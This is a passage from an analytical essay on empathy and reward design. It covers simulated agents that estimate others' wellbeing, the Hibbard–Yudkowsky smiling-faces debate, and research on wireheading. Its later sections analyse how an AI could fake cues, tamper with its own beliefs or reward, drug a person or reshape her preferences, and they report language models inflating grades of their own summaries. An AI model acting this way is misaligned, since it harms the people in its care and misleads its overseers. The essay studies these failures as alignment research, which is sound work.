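Let *p* be 0.5, *s* 6, *c* 2 and *k* 0.5. If *w* is 1, a 50% chance of suffering already feels half as bad as certainty. His expected loss is then 3 if he stays ignorant and 1.5 if he looks, so he looks. If *w* is 0.2, the loss from staying ignorant is only 0.6, so he turns away. If the punishment matched a person's honest estimate of the suffering, he would never have a reason to refuse free information, because he would feel the expected suffering either way. He benefits from refusing only if suffering that he hasn't confirmed, or isn't thinking about, feels less bad to him. The experiments suggest that this is true of many people.

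Grossman and Hua report that people look more when information is cheaper (lower *k*), when fairness costs less (lower *c*) and when a selfish choice is more likely to do harm (higher *p*). Other cost-benefit accounts would predict much the same, so these results are only weak support for this one.

Byrnes suggests that people pay attention to a suffering friend partly because of Approval Reward, since it is pleasant to imagine oneself as obviously compassionate. This surely matters, and Grossman and Hua cite evidence that people look more when they think others expect it. But wanting approval can also keep people away. Byrnes observes that someone who encounters a suffering person and doesn't fully help often gets more blame than someone who never went near. Vu similarly argues that moralizing threatens people's self-image and so encourages ignorance. The wish for approval therefore encourages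 looking mainly in people who already expect to help.

Another of Byrnes's reasons is involuntary attention. Anxiety can keep a worrying thought in mind whether or not the person wants it there, which means a *w* close to 1 in the calculation. This fits real encounters better than economic games. When the friend rings to say she is ill, the listener finds out before he can avoid it, whereas in the games the other person's payoff is a number that stays hidden until the participant presses a button.

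Byrnes also mentions love and a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them. Someone who enjoys his friend's company will call her anyway, so finding out how she is takes no extra effort, and *k* may even be negative. Of Byrnes's reasons, this one seems the most likely to explain why people keep in touch with friends who are ill for years, when there is little left to find out and nobody else is watching. Experiments with anonymous strangers can't test it, although Grossman and Hua note that studies in settings built on trust did not find the usual wilful ignorance.

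## Simulated agents that estimate how others are doing

A brain that recognizes another's suffering usually also reacts to it, so experimenters can't easily study recognition and reaction separately. They can in a simulation, because the programmer decides what an agent observes and what rewards it. An agent can observe its partner's state without being rewarded by it, or be rewarded by a state it can't observe.

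### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used a game based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each have a high or low energy level. One, the Possessor, has the food. At each step it either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets its partner's energy to high. The partner can't do anything. An agent with high energy that gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and then stays low until fed. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

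The reward comes from *homeostasis*, the tendency of a body to stay close to a preferred state. Each agent has a *drive*, a number that is larger the further its body is from that state, and the Possessor's reward is proportional to how much its drive falls from one step to the next. The drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when energy is high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, when it is low. Under *homeostatic coupling*, the partner's drive counts as part of the Possessor's own:

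```
coupled drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive
```

Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions.

| Condition | Observes partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food; episodes stay short |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food; episodes stay short |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, more than the partner needs; episodes are long |
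| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the partner is hungry; episodes are long |

To see why, suppose the Possessor has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food cuts the partner's drive from 3.0 to 0.05, which lowers the coupled drive by about 1.5. The Possessor misses a meal and so has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, an expected loss of about 0.3. Passing is therefore better by about 1.2. Without coupling, only the loss of 0.3 remains, so the Possessor eats the food even when it can clearly see that its partner is starving.

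In this step, passing is better than eating whenever the coupling weight is above 0.1, which is the Possessor's own chance of becoming hungry. If both agents have high energy, eating is better, because the Possessor would lose the same 0.3 by passing but spare its partner an expected loss that counts for only about 0.15. The same arithmetic explains why Possessors in the affective condition pass food wastefully. A Possessor that can't see its partner should pass food once the chance that the partner is hungry exceeds about 11%, which happens after just two steps without food.

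In two more complicated games, agents again learned to help only if their drives were coupled. In one game, the Possessor had to carry the food along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent that had an accident couldn't move until its partner fed it.

The cognitive condition was bound to fail in the first game, because eating is always best for the Possessor's own energy, whatever it knows about its partner. The success of coupling is not very surprising either. Sanyal (2026) warns that helping is easy to trivialize in simulations, since an agent may help only because its reward function already includes the other's welfare. The four conditions therefore illustrate a logical point more than they provide new evidence.

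### Prediction without concern

Predicting a partner could be more useful in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built players that learn to predict each other. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions both for their expected outcomes and for what they will learn. Leaving out the value of learning, each action's score is

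```
score = (1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff
```

where λ is a fixed number that the researchers choose. Pairs that learned to predict each other but had a λ of 0 cooperated together in 0% of rounds. With the same ability to predict and a λ of 0.6, pairs cooperated in 95%.

These players considered only the current round, so they couldn't use their predictions to win cooperation later. In another test, players with a λ of 0.3 faced a partner that copied their previous move. Planning two rounds ahead raised their cooperation from 47% to 95%. Foresight can therefore make up for weak concern if the partner returns favours, but this cooperation would last only as long as it benefited the players.

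Fixed concern also lets others exploit the player. When a player with a λ of 0.6 meets one that always defects, cooperating gives the defector 5, which adds 3 to the player's score, while defecting would add only 1. The player therefore keeps cooperating and receives no payoff itself, even though it predicts the defections almost perfectly. Albarracin and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet built, a version in which λ depends on how much the partner seems to care in return. This would work somewhat like the friend-or-enemy value in Byrnes's circuit.

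### Reading a partner by reading oneself

In the food game, the simulator gave the Possessor its partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then tried a version in which the Possessor had to infer it. Each agent displays an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed, randomly generated network computes from its energy. Both agents have the same network, just as animals of one species might show hunger in the same way. The Possessor knows its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression and uses the estimate in the coupled drive.

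This worked in both games where they tried it. In the game with the row of squares, episodes lasted about 2,100 steps on average when the estimate affected only the drive, and 2,600 to 2,800 when the Possessor also received information about its partner as input. Episodes lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor had that information but no coupling.

Unexpectedly, an untrained decoder with random settings also helped in this game. Episodes lasted about 1,600 steps with coupling alone, within the margin of error of the trained decoder's result, and about 1,100 to 1,200 in the full condition. Yoshida and Man don't explain this. Perhaps some random decoders happen to give their lowest drive when the partner is well fed, which would also explain why the results varied so much between runs. Whatever the reason, the partner's long survival doesn't prove that the Possessor is reading its hunger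 correctly.

Like the feeling-predictor in Byrnes's circuit, the decoder learns only from its owner's states, here simply because the programmer trains it on nothing else.

### Applying one's own reward model to others

An agent can also estimate how rewarding its partner's situation would be for itself, without inferring what the partner feels. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an early example, Empathic DQN. A simulated robot uses its own learned values to evaluate a scene in which it has swapped places with another agent. It then averages that value with the value of its own situation, weighted by a "selfishness" setting. In one test, a robot and a cat shared a room and could harm each other by colliding. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also took longer to learn to survive, because a harmed cat left the room and was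 no longer a danger. The researchers programmed the swap by hand, and it required information about the cat's surroundings even when the cat was out of the robot's sight.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, extended this kind of self-reference to groups in which every agent is learning. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions but never their rewards. If *o* is an observation, *a* an action, *o′* the next observation and *r* a reward, agent *i* judges agent *j* as follows:

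```
fit f_i to minimize (f_i(o_i, a_i, o_i′) − r_i)²    using only i's own experience
r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j′)                          i's estimate of j's reward
e_ij = d × previous e_ij + r̂_ij                     running total (d is below 1, so old rewards fade)
u_i  = r_i + F(e_i1, e_i2, …)                       the reward that i actually learns from
```

*F* is a social preference. A benevolent agent adds the average of the others' totals, multiplied by a weight. An inequity-averse agent subtracts a penalty for being behind the others and another for being ahead of them. In a second version of the method, the agent's reward stays the same and the estimates affect only how strongly it reinforces each action. The agent reinforces an action more strongly if the others did better than expected afterwards.

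The reward model *f* has no equivalent of the *pain is mine* feature in the two-feature model, because all its training examples are the agent's own. It therefore values another agent's apple as much as the agent's own. In Millidge's unplanned version of self-reference, later experience would correct this, but here others' outcomes never train *f*. The model can still forget what an apple is worth if the agent spends all its time on unrewarded work and stops seeing examples, so Mohamed and colleagues keep retraining it on stored memories of the agent's own rewards.

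They tested the method in three games:

- In Escape Room, with five agents, a door opens only if at least three of them pull a lever at the same time, which costs each of them 1. Every agent at the open door gets 10, so the best possible total is 17.
- In Clean Up, also with five agents, each apple is worth 1, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing.
- In Commons Harvest, with seven agents, apples grow back only near other apples, so eating the last ones in a patch destroys it. Agents can also fire a beam that costs the shooter 1 and the target 50.

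The table compares selfish agents with agents that see others' true rewards and agents that estimate them. Among the agents that estimate rewards, the benevolent ones use the second version of the method and the inequity-averse ones use the first.

| Agents | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
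| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

Estimates of others' rewards were enough to produce cooperation in Escape Room and Clean Up. An agent that has been at the open door has learned the reward there, so it can estimate what others gain when it pulls the lever for them. Commons Harvest was harder because the reward model relied on image features that had not been trained to recognize rewards, and the large beam penalty dominated what it learned. Seeing true rewards could also backfire in this game, because inequity-averse agents could see exactly who was ahead and had a reason to shoot them.

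In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think true rewards were misleading because an agent that has just eaten looks much better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. But the agents with estimates also had a look-ahead, which added what they would expect to earn from the other's position. The look-ahead doubled their harvest, and the agents with true rewards in the table didn't have it, so most of the advantage probably comes from looking ahead rather than from estimating.

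### Seeing only part of the map

In these experiments every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues repeated Clean Up and Commons Harvest with agents that saw only a 15 × 15 window around themselves. Benevolent agents that estimated how others were doing still harvested about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, and 1,725 with a memory. Inequity-averse agents that made estimates but had no memory harvested none.

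The look-ahead caused the problem. It estimated another agent's prospects from a small view of an unfamiliar part of the map, and the inequity-averse agents reacted to inequities that didn't exist. The reward estimates still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, and even agents given the true rewards harvested no apples with the look-ahead, compared with 573 without it. An agent can evidently know exactly what has just happened to another and still badly misjudge how the other will fare.

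The test is also easier than it seems because each agent still received the others' observations during training. The listener on the phone can't see what the friend sees and has only the friend's words to go on.

### Who does the work

The benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples of any group in the Clean Up table, but they had split into eaters and cleaners, and their earnings were very unequal. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. A benevolent agent's reward does not discourage this inequality, because an apple adds the same amount to the others' average whichever of them eats it. The inequity-averse agents with estimates each ate about a fifth of the apples and shared the cleaning much more evenly.

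Equality can also arise among agents that have no concern for one another. In Commons Harvest, the poorest member of a control group whose agents ignored one another ended up with 31.2 apples, more than the poorest member of any other group in the table.

In Escape Room, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. To spread the penalty, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a *standing ledger*, a long-run record of how well everyone has done, which reduces the agent's reward from its own gains when it has been ahead. The agents then shared the work, but the group's total fell about a quarter short of the best possible because they had no way to agree on whose turn it was. If each of five agents pulls the lever with a probability of 0.35, exactly three pull it only 18% of the time, which matched the simulations. Giving them a shared ledger of true rewards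 made little difference, so better knowledge of how others were doing would not have solved the problem.

### A partner that dislikes apples

Self-reference works in these games because an apple is good for everyone. Suppose an agent gains 1 from an apple, but its partner is allergic and loses 1. The agent uses its model of its own reward to estimate its partner's, so it estimates +1. If it gives the partner's reward a weight of 0.5 and loses 0.2 by handing over an apple, it expects to gain 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it hands over the apple. With the partner's true reward, the result would be 0.5 × (−1) − 0.2 = −0.7. The agent is rewarded for doing harm, and a larger weight on the partner's reward makes this worse by raising the reward it expects from handing over the apple. More experience of its own doesn't help, because its model of its own reward is already correct.

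Bussmann and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that what rewards one agent may not reward another. For example, a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not be. They suggested letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder difference in Clean Up, where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The poorest agent was still better off in the groups with estimates than in the groups with true rewards (101 against 1 for benevolent agents, and 224 against 117 for inequity-averse ones). But this doesn't show that self-reference is safe when preferences differ. In every group, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so even agents that could see the difference didn't act on it. All five agents also liked apples, so the estimates were wrong about how much an apple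 was worth but never about whether it was good or bad.

The agent has to learn from its partner's behaviour to correct an error like the one about the allergic partner. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. When she sees a man enjoying liquorice, she can understand his pleasure by imagining he is eating chocolate.

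Their program does this with an "imagination network", which alters the scene that the partner sees so that the agent can judge it by its own learned values. The network is trained to change the scene as little as possible while making it one in which the agent itself would choose to do what the partner actually did. If the partner keeps avoiding apples, the network should learn to replace them with something that the agent avoids, and the agent should stop offering apples.

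In one game, an agent could open a door for a trapped partner by stepping on a button. Selfish agents opened it in 44% of episodes, and the two versions of EMOTE opened it in 99% and 83%. In another layout, where one of the partner's pellets was behind the door, the rates were 9% for selfish agents and about 40% for EMOTE. The altered scenes from this second layout show that the network sometimes wrongly treated the button as something the partner wanted. It turned the button into one of the agent's own pellets because the partner kept moving towards the door behind the button.

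EMOTE still uses the agent's own values to estimate how much things matter to its partner. It assumes that for everything one agent values, there is something the other values about equally. It could therefore infer that a partner dislikes apples, but might not distinguish a mild dislike from a deadly allergy if both lead the partner to avoid them. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that it will also work poorly if the partner's goals are more complex than the agent's, or have little in common with them. For example, an agent that only collects pellets has no goal it can compare with a partner's wish to explore.

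### Keeping a reward after its source has gone

In all these programs, the social part of the reward lasts for as long as the agent learns. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied what happens when the person giving that reward eventually leaves. A simulated caregiver rewarded a learner whenever another player reached a green square, which the player could do only if the learner moved a boulder out of the way. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary learner soon stopped helping, as Byrnes would expect. Another learner had trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it then used those predictions as its rewards. It kept helping, even in new layouts.

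As with Byrnes's self-fulfilling predictor, the internal model's output is the reward, so no later shortfall in reward corrects it, and its mistakes last too. In a simpler game without a second player, the researchers trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the learner found loops that scored highly on the model, so its internal reward rose while it reached the goal less often.

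The helpful learner may also not care how the other player is doing. The caregiver rewarded a visible event, the player's arrival at the square, so the learner could keep moving boulders without any idea what the player wanted. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver had rewarded moving the boulder, the learner would have come to value that instead.

### What small games cannot show

The agents in these programs do not have to find another's wellbeing in a learned world model, because the partner's state, expression or point of view always comes through an input that the programmer has assigned to the partner. Experiments with language models come somewhat closer to this problem, because the models have to infer feelings from text.

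Partners in the food game also always show their true state, because a partner's energy completely determines its expression and the Possessor can change that expression only by feeding it. If the Possessor could make a starving partner look contented without feeding it, its decoder would estimate high energy and its coupled drive would fall just as if it had passed the food. The Possessor also can't avoid information about its partner, because its reward includes the partner's estimated drive at every step, whereas people in the experiments on wilful ignorance could avoid such information by not pressing a button.

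The games give only weak evidence on whether empathy could arise as a by-product of selfish learning. Selfish agents hardly ever learned to help, which favours Byrnes's view over Millidge's. But the researchers mainly measured the agents' behaviour, which a small or temporary value placed on another's state might not change. The Possessor also receives its own energy and its partner's through separate inputs, which makes it less likely to confuse the two.

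A more demanding game could adapt the two-lever test suggested for rats. One button would feed the partner, and another, which takes less effort to press, would only make it look fed. A Possessor rewarded by its partner's expression should press the easier button. A Possessor that prefers to feed its partner would need a world model that tracks the partner's hunger as well as its expression, and a reward tied to that hunger.

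## Arguments about rewarding an AI for human happiness

In the food game, the Possessor learned to feed its partner because its reward depended on the partner's expression. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed a similar reward for far more capable machines, based on the happiness of people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this learned ability into more intelligent machines, so that actions that made people happy would be reinforced. He preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he feared that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them.

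The proposal avoids the genome's grounding problem because the classifier takes camera and microphone input, so nobody has to find the concept of happiness inside the AI's learned world model. Hibbard also saw that the reward could go wrong, for example if rewarding average happiness reinforced behaviour that led to the deaths of unhappy people.

### The smiling-faces objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in a mailing-list exchange with Hibbard (2003) that a drug he called "euphoride" or vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces would also satisfy such a machine. The machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins. In a later, better-known version, the machine fills the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

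Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would do more than react to smiles. It would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour, and this model would connect happiness with family, food, friends and freedom. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

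This example supports Yudkowsky. If the sound itself were Hibbard's reward, a better model of the world would only make it clearer to him that a recording would work just as well. He rejects the recording because he cares about his wife's happiness, and the sound is just his evidence of it.

In a June 2006 mailing-list reply, Hibbard argued instead that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than any person can, and so wouldn't mistake a molecular drawing for a smile. By then he had also revised the proposal so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, and agreement from the people it recognized would reinforce what it learned.

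Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that telling two images apart is easy, but learning which ones people would count as smiles is much harder. If the training examples are a few smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits them as well as one that doesn't. There are 2^65,536 black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and vastly more ways to sort them into smiles and everything else, so the rule the machine learns depends almost entirely on how it generalizes. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't help, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. He thought the revised proposal would lead the machine to mass-produce whatever it classified as people agreeing.

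Counting possible rules makes the problem look harder than it is, because real learners strongly favour some rules and often generalize much as people do. Hibbard was probably right that a very capable AI could tell a person from a drawing. But the AI's reward comes from the classifier, so the classifier has to make this distinction correctly for everything the AI might build, including things nobody imagined when training the classifier.

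Hibbard later conceded a different mistake. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he considered the smiley-face argument moot. The problem he conceded is in one way worse than the smiley faces, because it could arise even if the AI recognized happiness perfectly and the modified people were really happy.

### Three designs and the delusion box

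Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly woman called Anna. Its designers could make her wellbeing matter to it in three ways:

- **Reward for a cue.** A face reader scores whatever the robot's camera shows, and the score is the reward.
- **Reward for the current estimate.** The robot uses its whole world model to estimate how Anna is, and the estimate at each moment is the reward.
- **Plans scored by predicted wellbeing.** Before acting, the robot uses its present model to predict how Anna would fare under each plan, and it picks the best plan. What it will believe afterwards doesn't affect the score.

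Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would choose to deceive themselves. They imagined a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. An ideal planner that receives its reward through its senses would set the box to show the maximum reward for ever. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average of *r* without the box, it will use the box once it is more than 1/(2 − *r*) sure that the box exists, if not sooner. When *r* is 0.4, this threshold is 62.5%.

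Ring and Orseau argued that agents would also use the box if their goal was to see certain observations or to predict observations correctly. Of the four types they considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent would not use it constantly, because it can't learn much from output it chose itself.

A robot with a cue reward has the same motive to deceive itself as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent. It could show its camera a film of Anna smiling and ignore the real Anna. Whether the other two designs create this motive depends on how the robot's estimates respond to its actions.

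### Why a forced smile gains nothing

Let Anna's wellbeing be 0.8 on a good day and 0.2 on a bad one. One day in three is good, so her wellbeing averages 0.4. She smiles at the robot on 90% of good days and 30% of bad ones, so she smiles on half of all days. The face reader outputs 0.9 for any smile and 0.1 otherwise.

If the robot just looks at her and sees a smile, the chance that she is having a good day rises to 60% and its estimate rises to 0.56. If she isn't smiling, the estimate falls to 0.24. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is still 0.4.

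Now suppose the robot makes her smile by stimulating her cheek muscles, and assume she doesn't feel it. The face reader outputs 0.9. But the robot's model includes that the robot caused the smile, and that she would be smiling whether her day was good or bad. The smile is therefore no evidence about her day, and the estimate stays at 0.4.

This holds for any act and any evidence. Let *a* be the act, *d* the evidence that the robot receives afterwards, and *w* Anna's wellbeing:

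```
later estimate          = Σ_w  w × P(w | a, d)
expected later estimate = Σ_d  P(d | a) × Σ_w  w × P(w | a, d)
                        = Σ_w  w × P(w | a)
                        = expected wellbeing given the act
```

The third line follows because P(d | a) × P(w | a, d) is the probability of *w* and *d* together, and summing it over all possible evidence gives the probability of *w* alone. If the model is correct, the robot can raise its expected later estimate only by doing something that raises Anna's expected wellbeing. It also gains nothing by avoiding bad news, unlike the people who preferred not to learn how their choices affected someone else.

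The result assumes that the robot remembers what it did and changes its estimates only in response to evidence. The table shows what happens when the robot can also break these conditions. In the last row, it repairs Anna's hearing aid, which makes two days in three good.

| What the robot does | Average cue reward | Average later estimate | Wellbeing predicted beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
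| Forces a smile | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shows its camera a film of her smiling | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Forces a smile, then erases its memory of doing so | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Overwrites its own estimate with 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Repairs her hearing aid | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A robot with a cue reward gets the most reward by faking a smile. A robot rewarded by its current estimate of Anna's wellbeing gains nothing from a fake smile alone, but it still has a motive to tamper with its own memory or beliefs. Only the robot that scores plans by predicted wellbeing ranks repairing the hearing aid highest, because its present model predicts that changing its beliefs would not help Anna.

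Hibbard had made a similar argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He wanted them to be well, so he avoided delusions that would stop him from knowing how they were. He proposed that an AI should likewise infer a model of its environment, including states it can't observe, and use the model to calculate the value of an outcome.

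Hibbard proved for one small example that such an agent refuses the delusion box. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses a hidden variable, which follows a pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. If it used the box, it would lose track of the pattern and guess less accurately. The proof does not cover an agent like the care robot, because Hibbard's agent cannot change the hidden variable. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would have no reason to keep looking.

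An agent that scores outcomes by the state of the world can still deceive itself if the designer picks the wrong state. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent whose utility depends on the reward signal it perceives, which is part of the world. This agent gets the most utility from a delusion that fixes the signal at its maximum.

### Errors that a search can find

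A robot that plans consistently never expects to fool itself, even if its model is wrong, because the calculation above works with any set of probabilities. A wrong model instead causes harm by leading the robot to expect that a plan will help Anna when it won't.

Searching through many plans makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose every plan the robot considers would leave Anna at 0.4, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best-looking plan has a predicted wellbeing of about 0.55 out of 10 plans, 0.72 out of 1,000 and 0.89 out of a million. If the robot considers 1,000 of these useless plans and one that would really raise her wellbeing to 0.6, it picks the better plan only about one time in eight. A robot that knew how large its errors were could mark down plans that look too good. But it would have to know this for plans unlike any it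 had tried, for which it has the least evidence.

Errors in the robot's concept of a happy person could be worse than random ones. Yudkowsky's point about training examples applies to learned world models as well as face classifiers. The robot could know that it had built a billion mannequins and still count them as happy people. Basing the reward on a model removes the motive to fake evidence but doesn't guarantee that the model's concept of happiness matches ours.

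In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepted that his approach needs an accurate model, but thought that inaccurate models would cause much simpler failures. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But accidental errors like this are as likely to make a plan look too bad as too good, whereas an agent searching for the highest-scoring plan tends to choose plans that its errors make look too good.

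The reward function must also read the model correctly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that rewards based on an agent's beliefs prevent tampering with the input only if the reward function interprets those beliefs accurately. Otherwise the agent may get reward by entering belief states that the reward function misreads. Further training can also cause misreading. A model might represent 90% confidence that Anna is well as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. An unchanged reward function would then reward the robot for making her miserable. This is the grounding problem again, since the right way to read a model's state depends on what the model has learned.

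All this concerns agents that plan, but an agent that learns by trial and error can start to tamper without a plan, because tampering happened to bring reward. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a reward that, like the Possessor's, depends on how much the agent's needs fall. Simulated agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned some reward for relieving three needs along the way, and more for reaching the goal. Without any way to tamper, they learned the task in 71 of 80 runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs to zero, they learned it in only 2 of 80.

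The agents would have earned more reward by solving the task. Relief from all three needs could total at most 0.75 per episode, and in every layout that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than that. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough for the agents to learn the task in every run. So even a proof that tampering earns less reward can't guarantee that a learner will avoid it.

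Language models can also learn to inflate estimates of their own performance. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained small models to summarize news articles and then grade their own summaries. When the grade was the reward, it rose to about 0.95, while the actual quality score stayed at about 0.05. Models trained on the actual score reached about 0.20. The models that set their own reward could output any grade, so they resemble the robot that overwrites its estimate rather than one that only responds to evidence. When the grade didn't affect the reward, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so removing the incentive to cheat doesn't make an estimate accurate.

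### The pointers problem

Even an accurate model of the world may not contain the things that people care about. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls this the *pointers problem*. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the observation that people value hidden states in their own world models. They want others, including people they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living well, and never find out.

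An AI that learns from people's judgements can easily miss this. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which are better. The person rates worlds lower if their pictures include mass graves, but overlooks massacres that the pictures don't show. The AI could then learn that people mainly object to massacres that make the news.

Giving the AI the person's own concepts and telling it to use those may not be enough. The person's world model may be wrong, in which case an AI that uses it will make bad predictions. If the AI uses its own better model, that model may contain nothing that matches what the person values. Wentworth's extreme case is someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

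Abram Demski's 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* gives a more realistic example. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as one underlying condition. An AI might model each of these problems in detail without a single variable for depression itself. Someone who asks it to cure depression doesn't want it to persuade everyone that depression is gone, or to fall back on a cruder theory.

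Demski suggests that the AI should use whatever model people would trust to track what they care about. For example, many people would trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves. The AI's estimate should follow the truth as people understand it, not just match their own estimates, because the AI could make them match by fooling people. This standard is sensible, but people can be wrong about whom to trust, and a persuasive AI could exploit that.

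The problem is probably less severe for pain than for depression or a meaningful life. Wentworth thinks even an alien would find the concept of a tree useful, because the same pattern occurs in many places and examining one tree tells you about others. Pain is similar, since anyone who predicts human behaviour needs to know when people are hurting. But the AI would still need to keep track of the concept as its model changed. A reward tied to one variable in an old model might stop tracking pain when the model was revised, much as if a man stopped caring about a sick friend because doctors had revised her diagnosis.

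### Pleasure, preferences or a good life

An AI that understands all of a person's concepts would still need to know which of them to promote. Suppose the care robot could secretly give Anna a drug that would keep her content for the rest of her life. She would sit by the window, enjoy the light and stop calling her sister.

If wellbeing is pleasure, giving Anna the drug would earn the agent a high reward even if its model of her were correct, because she really would feel good. Robin Lee Powell made this objection in a mailing-list exchange with Hibbard (June 2006), arguing that an AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the AI should promote long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. Powell answered that leaving the pleasure centres on is long-term life satisfaction, or that the AI could switch on the "satisfaction centers".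 Hibbard disagreed, because most people wouldn't describe someone whose pleasure centres were always on as satisfied with life, and he expected the AI to share their judgement.

Powell is right if life satisfaction means a feeling, or whatever Anna would say about her life, since a drug could change either. But Hibbard went on to describe it as being active, having love and meaningful work, and enjoying intelligent conversation. If it means that, Powell is wrong, and the drug is clearly bad for Anna because she has lost her sister's company. Someone must still decide what counts, however. A robot that rewarded itself for Anna's social life might make her go to parties when she was happy reading a book.

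The remaining possibility is that wellbeing is getting what one wants. If Anna doesn't want the drug, giving it to her is bad for her, however pleasant it feels. This view also explains why it would be bad to tell her falsely that her sister is well, since she wants her sister to be well, not just to believe it. But the drug could change what she wants, and she might then be glad to have had it. If her later preferences count as much as her present ones, the robot has a reason to change her preferences to ones it can easily satisfy, which is the error Hibbard admitted in 2012.

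The robot could judge plans by what Anna wants now. Hibbard uses this reasoning to explain why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. He cares about his health and his wife now, and addiction would make him stop. This resembles scoring plans with the robot's present model, except that here Anna's present preferences stay fixed. It gives the right answer about the drug, but it also makes the robot ignore changes that most people would welcome. The robot would keep serving a teenager's ambitions after she had outgrown them, and would assign no value to a conversation that changed her mind for good reasons.

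Judging by present preferences therefore handles the drug case best, but it needs some way to distinguish changes in preferences that come from growing up from those that come from manipulation. Powell objected to Hibbard's design partly because it did not separately account for what people say they want. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. In the drug case, though, Anna's stated wish conflicts with her later emotions, since she says no beforehand but would be happy afterwards.

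### Leaving the AI uncertain

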